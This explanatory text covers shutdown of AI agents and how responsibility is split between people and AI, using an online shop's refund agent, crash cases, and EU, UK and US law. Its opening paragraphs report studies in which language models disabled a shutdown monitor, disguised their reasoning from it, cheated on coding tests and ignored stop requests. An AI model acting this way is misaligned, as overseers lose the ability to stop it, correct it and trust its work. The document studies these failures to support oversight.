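The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa apply to small tabular settings, where the agent can visit every state repeatedly. A language model will never encounter most possible conversations. Developers also usually train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust the model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and left a precise account to future work.

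Nayebi's and Hudson's theorems are not limited to tables, but they have not yet produced a guarantee for a trained language model. Nayebi suggests ways to calculate the five scores for such a model, and the proof then depends on their accuracy. Hudson tested the new goal on three language models by describing it in the prompt, without any training. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt gave the ordinary goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% with the new goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning from the monitor also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on the tests about 92% of the time, so the new goal made them easier to catch and stop but did not make them cheat less.

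Biyani and colleagues measured how seven models respond to stop requests during software tasks when the models have a tool to check whether a request is genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. The highest failure rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%. Without the tool, Fable 5's failure rate on the third set rose from zero to 23.0%, but it obeyed only 1 of 32 false requests hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones.

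Given these failure rates, the shop's stop button should work even if the language model does not follow an instruction to stop. The button can cut off the agent's access to the payment tool, with the precautions for stopping in mid-action. The shop should also mark every forced stop in its logs before using the logs for training. Otherwise the next version may learn that expensive orders tend to fail, when an employee actually stopped them.

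## Assigning responsibility between people and the AI

When something goes wrong, the shop has to find out which of its assumptions failed and who was responsible for keeping it true. This is much quicker if the shop assigned each assumption to someone before the agent started work.

### The assumption register

An *assumption register* lists every assumption a proof depends on, each with an owner, evidence that it holds, a monitor that would reveal a failure, and the consequence if it fails. Ciliberto and colleagues propose something similar for contracts with AI agents, in which the parties record each remaining assumption and who agrees to take responsibility for it.

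Suppose the shop has proved that its agent never takes an order's refunds above 100 dollars in total unless a manager approved that payment. It also relies on managers to turn down refunds that customers aren't owed. Its register might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Monitor | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the check | Head of payments | The provider rejected test payments that bypassed the check | Nightly search for agent payments missing from the check's log | Cancel the agent's access to payments |
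| Employees record every manual refund before the agent next acts on the order | Customer service manager | 299 past manual refunds, none missing from the records | Nightly comparison with the provider's statement | Stop the agent on that order until someone corrects the records |
| Only managers can sign approvals | Security lead | The check rejected test approvals from other accounts | Weekly review of who can approve | Cancel the account's unused approvals and review its past ones |
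| The running program is the one in the proof | Release engineer | Hashes recorded at the release | Comparison of hashes at every start | The agent does not start |
| Managers catch at least 80% of wrong requests | Head of finance | Managers caught 170 of 200 fake requests | 50 fake requests a month | Add a second approver |

The proof of the cap relies on the first four assumptions but not the fifth. If managers become careless, more wrong refunds go out, but each one above the cap still has a manager's approval. The shop should note which claim each row supports, so that if an assumption fails, people don't doubt a claim that doesn't depend on it.

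If the 299 refunds were a random sample, the shop can be 95% confident that employees forget fewer than about 1 in 100. Catching 170 of 200 fake requests is just enough for 95% confidence in the 80% figure, but only if the fakes resemble the agent's real mistakes.

An owner must be able to carry out the consequence stated in their row. If the customer service manager can't stop the agent, that row needs a different owner. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a similar duty for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A shop doesn't need a department for each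 responsibility, but someone other than the row's owner should check the evidence in each row.

### What to log

If a proof is valid and all its assumptions hold, so does the property it proves. So if the agent takes an order above 100 dollars without approval, either an assumption was false or the proof is wrong. If the proof is valid and every monitor reports that its assumption held, either a monitor missed a violation or the register omits an assumption.

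The property can also hold by luck. Suppose an employee forgets to record a refund of 10 dollars and the order's true total ends at 70. The cap held, but the guarantee was not in force, because the agent would have gone past 100 if the customer had asked for more. To tell the difference afterwards, the shop needs a record of:

- the exact versions of the program, settings and specification in use;
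- the information on which the agent and the check acted, such as the recorded total;
- who or what had control at each moment, and which protections stayed on during an override;
- every override, edit, approval and handover, with the person's identity and what their screen showed;
- every warning, and when it reached the person;
- the result of each monitor, including any periods when it was not running.

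The payment console's clock has to agree with the agent's. If it runs two seconds ahead, the shop may be unable to tell whether an employee recorded a refund before the agent acted. Neither the agent nor anyone whose conduct the log might be used to explain should be able to alter it.

### Degree of responsibility

Such a log can show what each party did, but not how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure of this. An action is decisive if the outcome would not have happened without it. A party's *degree of responsibility* is

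1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action becomes decisive. If the action was not a cause at all, the score is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters scores 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

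Suppose the agent proposes a 150-dollar refund that the shop doesn't owe, and a manager approves it. If the agent had not proposed the refund, or the manager had refused it, the shop would have kept its money. Each action is decisive without any other change, so k is 0 and each party scores 1.

Now suppose the shop has blocked a customer for fraud, and either the agent or an employee can lift the block. Both lift it, and the customer cheats the shop again. If the agent alone had left the block in place, the employee's action would still have let the customer in. The agent's action is decisive only if one other thing changes, which is that the employee leaves the block in place. So k is 1 and the agent scores 1/2. The employee also scores 1/2, for the same reason.

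A court can't use these scores as shares to divide compensation, because they add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. They also create an odd incentive, because the shop could reduce everyone's score by letting more people cause the same harm. If three employees and the agent all lift the block, for example, each scores 1/4.

The scores also depend on how the investigator describes the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy scores 0 because his rock never touched the bottle. Suzy scores 1 if the investigator may imagine a case in which she didn't throw and Billy threw but missed. If the investigator rules that out because Billy never misses, Suzy scores 1/2. Two honest investigators could disagree in the same way about an AI agent and an employee who acted seconds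 apart.

Lawyers have a related yes-or-no test called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares NESS with the structural definition of causation and reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people more readily call an unusual event a cause. So if managers approve nearly everything, an investigator may see the approval as routine and the agent's proposal as the cause, although both score 1.

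The measure may be more useful before an incident. Chockler and Halpern suggest applying it to a good outcome to find out how well a system tolerates faults. If both the shop's check and the provider's own limit would block a $900 payment, each scores 1/2 for blocking it, and the payment is still blocked if one of them fails. If only the check would block it, the check scores 1. An assumption in the register that scores 1 for the guarantee needs the strongest evidence, because nothing else protects the property.

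### Knowledge, time and authority

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a manager who approved a bad refund gets a responsibility score of 1, regardless of whether they could have known it was bad, had ten minutes or two seconds to decide, or had been told by their boss to approve everything. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, although they consider both necessary for moral judgements.

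Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the manager knows that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and has no other information about this one. The manager's blame for approving it is then 0.02. If the order's history showed that the customer had already received a replacement, a manager who read it would be almost certain that the refund was wrong, so blame based on that information would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern accept both calculations. The first uses what the manager believed, which matters for intent, and the second uses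 what they should have known, which matters when a court asks whether they took enough care. The shop therefore has to log what the manager's screen showed and what other information was available.

The formula has no term for time, but an investigator can partly account for time limits by restricting which alternatives count as possible. If no person could have stopped a car in the 0.2 seconds after a warning, the investigator should exclude "the driver stops after the warning." The investigator should treat authority similarly, since an employee who was not allowed to refuse had no real alternative.

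Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) instead measure how much a person contributes to outcomes beyond what the automation already determines. In its simplest form, their Responsibility Quantification model gives the human share as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the outcome, Y is the automation's output, and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know what the automation recommended.

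Suppose the agent recommends paying half of all claims and rejecting the rest. If the manager always follows the recommendation, the recommendation determines the decision and the manager's share of responsibility is 0. If the manager overrides 1% of the recommendations to pay and 1% of the recommendations to reject, the share is about 8%. At 10% of each, it is about 47%. The model accounts for time and authority indirectly, because a person who is rushed or whom the machine can overrule usually has less influence on the outcome.

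Under this model, a manager who approves everything bears almost no causal responsibility, even if they had time to read each claim and chose not to, while one who ignores the agent and tosses a coin bears 100%. The number measures average influence, so the shop can't use it to decide who was at fault in a single case, but can use it to detect that its human reviewer has no effect. In two laboratory experiments that Douer and Meyer published in 2021, the model's predictions correlated strongly with both the influence people had and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was best.

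### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France 447, whose crew received control just as the aircraft lost its stall protection.

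Proofs can make it easier to blame the operator unfairly. If a company can show that its component was correct as long as the operator responded within 5 seconds, an operator who took 6 seconds appears to be the only one at fault. But the company chose the 5-second assumption, and the proof supports that conclusion only if the assumption was reasonable.

The opposing view is that a person with authority must remain answerable. An AI agent can't pay compensation or go to prison, and Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law doesn't generally recognise it as a person that must answer for a breach. If operators could always blame the machine, they would have less reason to be careful, and the assumptions about them would fail more often. In their 2018 account of *meaningful human control*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require at least one person who designs or operates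 the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An operator should answer for a duty they had the knowledge, time and authority to perform, and whoever assigned an impossible duty should answer for assigning it. Real cases are harder to judge because an operator may be able to perform a duty at any given moment but be unlikely to keep it up for hours.

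### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

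The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then over 100 metres away and could have stopped within 40 metres under ordinary hard braking (5 m/s²). But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator heard the first alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

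Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, that system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator, the driving software or, in most of the simulations, the Volvo's brakes could each have prevented the crash alone, so each failure was decisive and has a responsibility score of 1, or close to it. Two of the three failures came from Uber's engineering decisions.

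The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the register's terms, Uber relied on the assumption that the operator was watching but rarely used the monitor it had for that assumption.

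Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's description matches who was punished, but only partly matches the facts. The operator had far more than 0.2 seconds to react, because the job was to watch the road whether or not an alert sounded, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It was therefore reasonable to hold the operator responsible, but much less reasonable that nobody at Uber was charged over the delay, the disabled automatic braking or the unused recordings, since Uber had more knowledge, time and authority than the operator.

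### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the second case, which centers on an override. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance features on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but the automatic steering stayed on. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe.

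About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never braked. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. Six years later, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency brakes. A log should therefore record which protections remain on during an override.

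McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. Braking at 5 m/s², he could have stopped in about 250 feet. He also accepted that reacting to stop signs was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. His inattention was decisive and scores 1.

Tesla's score is harder to determine. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs named three missing safeguards: a map limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to check that the driver is watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. If one of them would have prevented the crash, its absence also scores 1. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and no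 log can show whether he would have.

The jury could hold both McGee and Tesla responsible. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom had ruled before the trial that McGee's careless driving did not by itself make him solely responsible, especially as he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

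Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla has to pay 42.6 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages. The compensation covers Tesla's third of a total loss of about 129 million. McGee had settled separately. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. The reduced award would be about 128 million dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

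The Chamber's brief argues that responsibility lies with the human because the driver overrode the car's safety features, everyone knew drivers had to stay alert, and the missing safeguards were not standard in 2019. It adds that brakes that react to objects outside the lane would also react to objects that aren't there, which could cause rear-end crashes. It also warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety features.

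The point about braking is fair, since a filter that often intervenes needlessly can do harm. The argument is weaker for the map limit. Tesla's manual already told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, so the limit would only have enforced Tesla's own assumption. General Motors had sold a system with both a map limit and a driver-facing camera since 2017.

Tesla also had unusually good evidence of this driver's inattention. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of it. An assumption register would have listed "the driver watches the road" with a monitor that had detected 23 failures and a consequence, losing Autopilot, that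 the driver could undo in a few seconds.

McGee was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he had the time and means to prevent the crash. But holding him solely responsible would have ignored what Tesla knew. Assigning the larger share of responsibility to McGee and the rest to Tesla seems reasonable on these facts, though no formula yields the exact split of 67 and 33 percent. The punitive award, almost five times the compensation, is a separate question and the part of the verdict more open to challenge.

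### The EU AI Act: oversight and modification

European law assigns some of these responsibilities in advance. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that tells its staff never to reverse the model's decisions would therefore have trouble claiming that they oversee it. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

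These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, reports that the delay to December 2027 covers stand-alone systems, while the rules for high-risk systems built into products start on 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the human-oversight duties for stand-alone systems did not change.

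The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, with all a provider's duties, and requires a new assessment of the system. A *substantial modification* is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If the lender retrains a credit model it bought and the original assessment no longer covers it, the lender takes over responsibility from the seller. Reversing the model's decision on one application is an override and does not modify the system.

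The legal test is looser than the mathematical one. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning while in use. The legal assessment of such a system could therefore remain valid after its weights change, even though a proof about the old weights no longer applies. An organisation needs to track whether the assessment is still valid and whether the proof still applies.

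### Who pays: the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties but does not decide who compensates a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers part of this gap. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they are not at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that as long as manufacturers control the software, they can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. EU countries must pass national laws to carry out the directive, and Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

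Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Editing a system can therefore shift responsibility to the person who edits it, as under the AI Act. A driver who presses the accelerator has not modified the car, so this rule does not make the driver liable as its manufacturer.

The driver's mistake also matters less under the Directive than in Florida, because a manufacturer's liability to a victim does not shrink when a third party's action contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car like McGee's defective, the people beside the Tahoe could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The manufacturer's liability can fall if the injured person was at fault. The Directive's recitals also treat some lapses in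 users' concentration as foreseeable, so a manufacturer can't assume that users will always pay attention.

Logs matter more under these rules because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't. A company that can't show which protections were on would struggle to defend itself.

The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault when an agent injures someone, but not when it loses someone's money. If the shop's agent overpays a customer, the shop has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier or prove negligence under national law.

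The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of suppliers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

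### The UK's rule for handovers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible when control passes between a person and a car. It lets the government authorise features that drive a car while a *user-in-charge* sits in the driver's seat. While such a feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

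When the car issues a transition demand, this immunity continues until the person takes control or a set transition period runs out, whichever comes first. After that, a person who is still reading can be prosecuted as the driver.

The Act balances this by requiring that the person can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and must also handle a failure to respond safely. The company is therefore responsible for giving adequate notice, and the person for responding to it. This is better than the arrangement in Tempe, where the operator had to notice failures that the car did not announce. But it relies on a period long enough for slow people as well as average ones. If the period is 10 seconds, someone who needs 12 will lose the immunity before taking control.

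Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim before responsibility is settled, and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

McGee would have had no immunity under the Act, because Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think such a car drives itself. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

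### Who could order a stop in the United States

Most of these rules assign responsibility for an action or its consequences. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also covers who may order an AI system to stop. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and it is not law.

The power would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

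- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

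The order would have to be proportionate. It could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

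The bill covers only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, although the Secretary could update these definitions. The shop would not qualify, but the company that supplies its language model might. An order that the shop had no part in could then cut off its agent's model in the middle of a refund.

When writing the general rules on shutdown, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement or require the company to wait for a safe stopping point. The shop would therefore need to add a row to its register for the assumption that its model stays available, and assign it an owner who can finish or reverse payments by hand.
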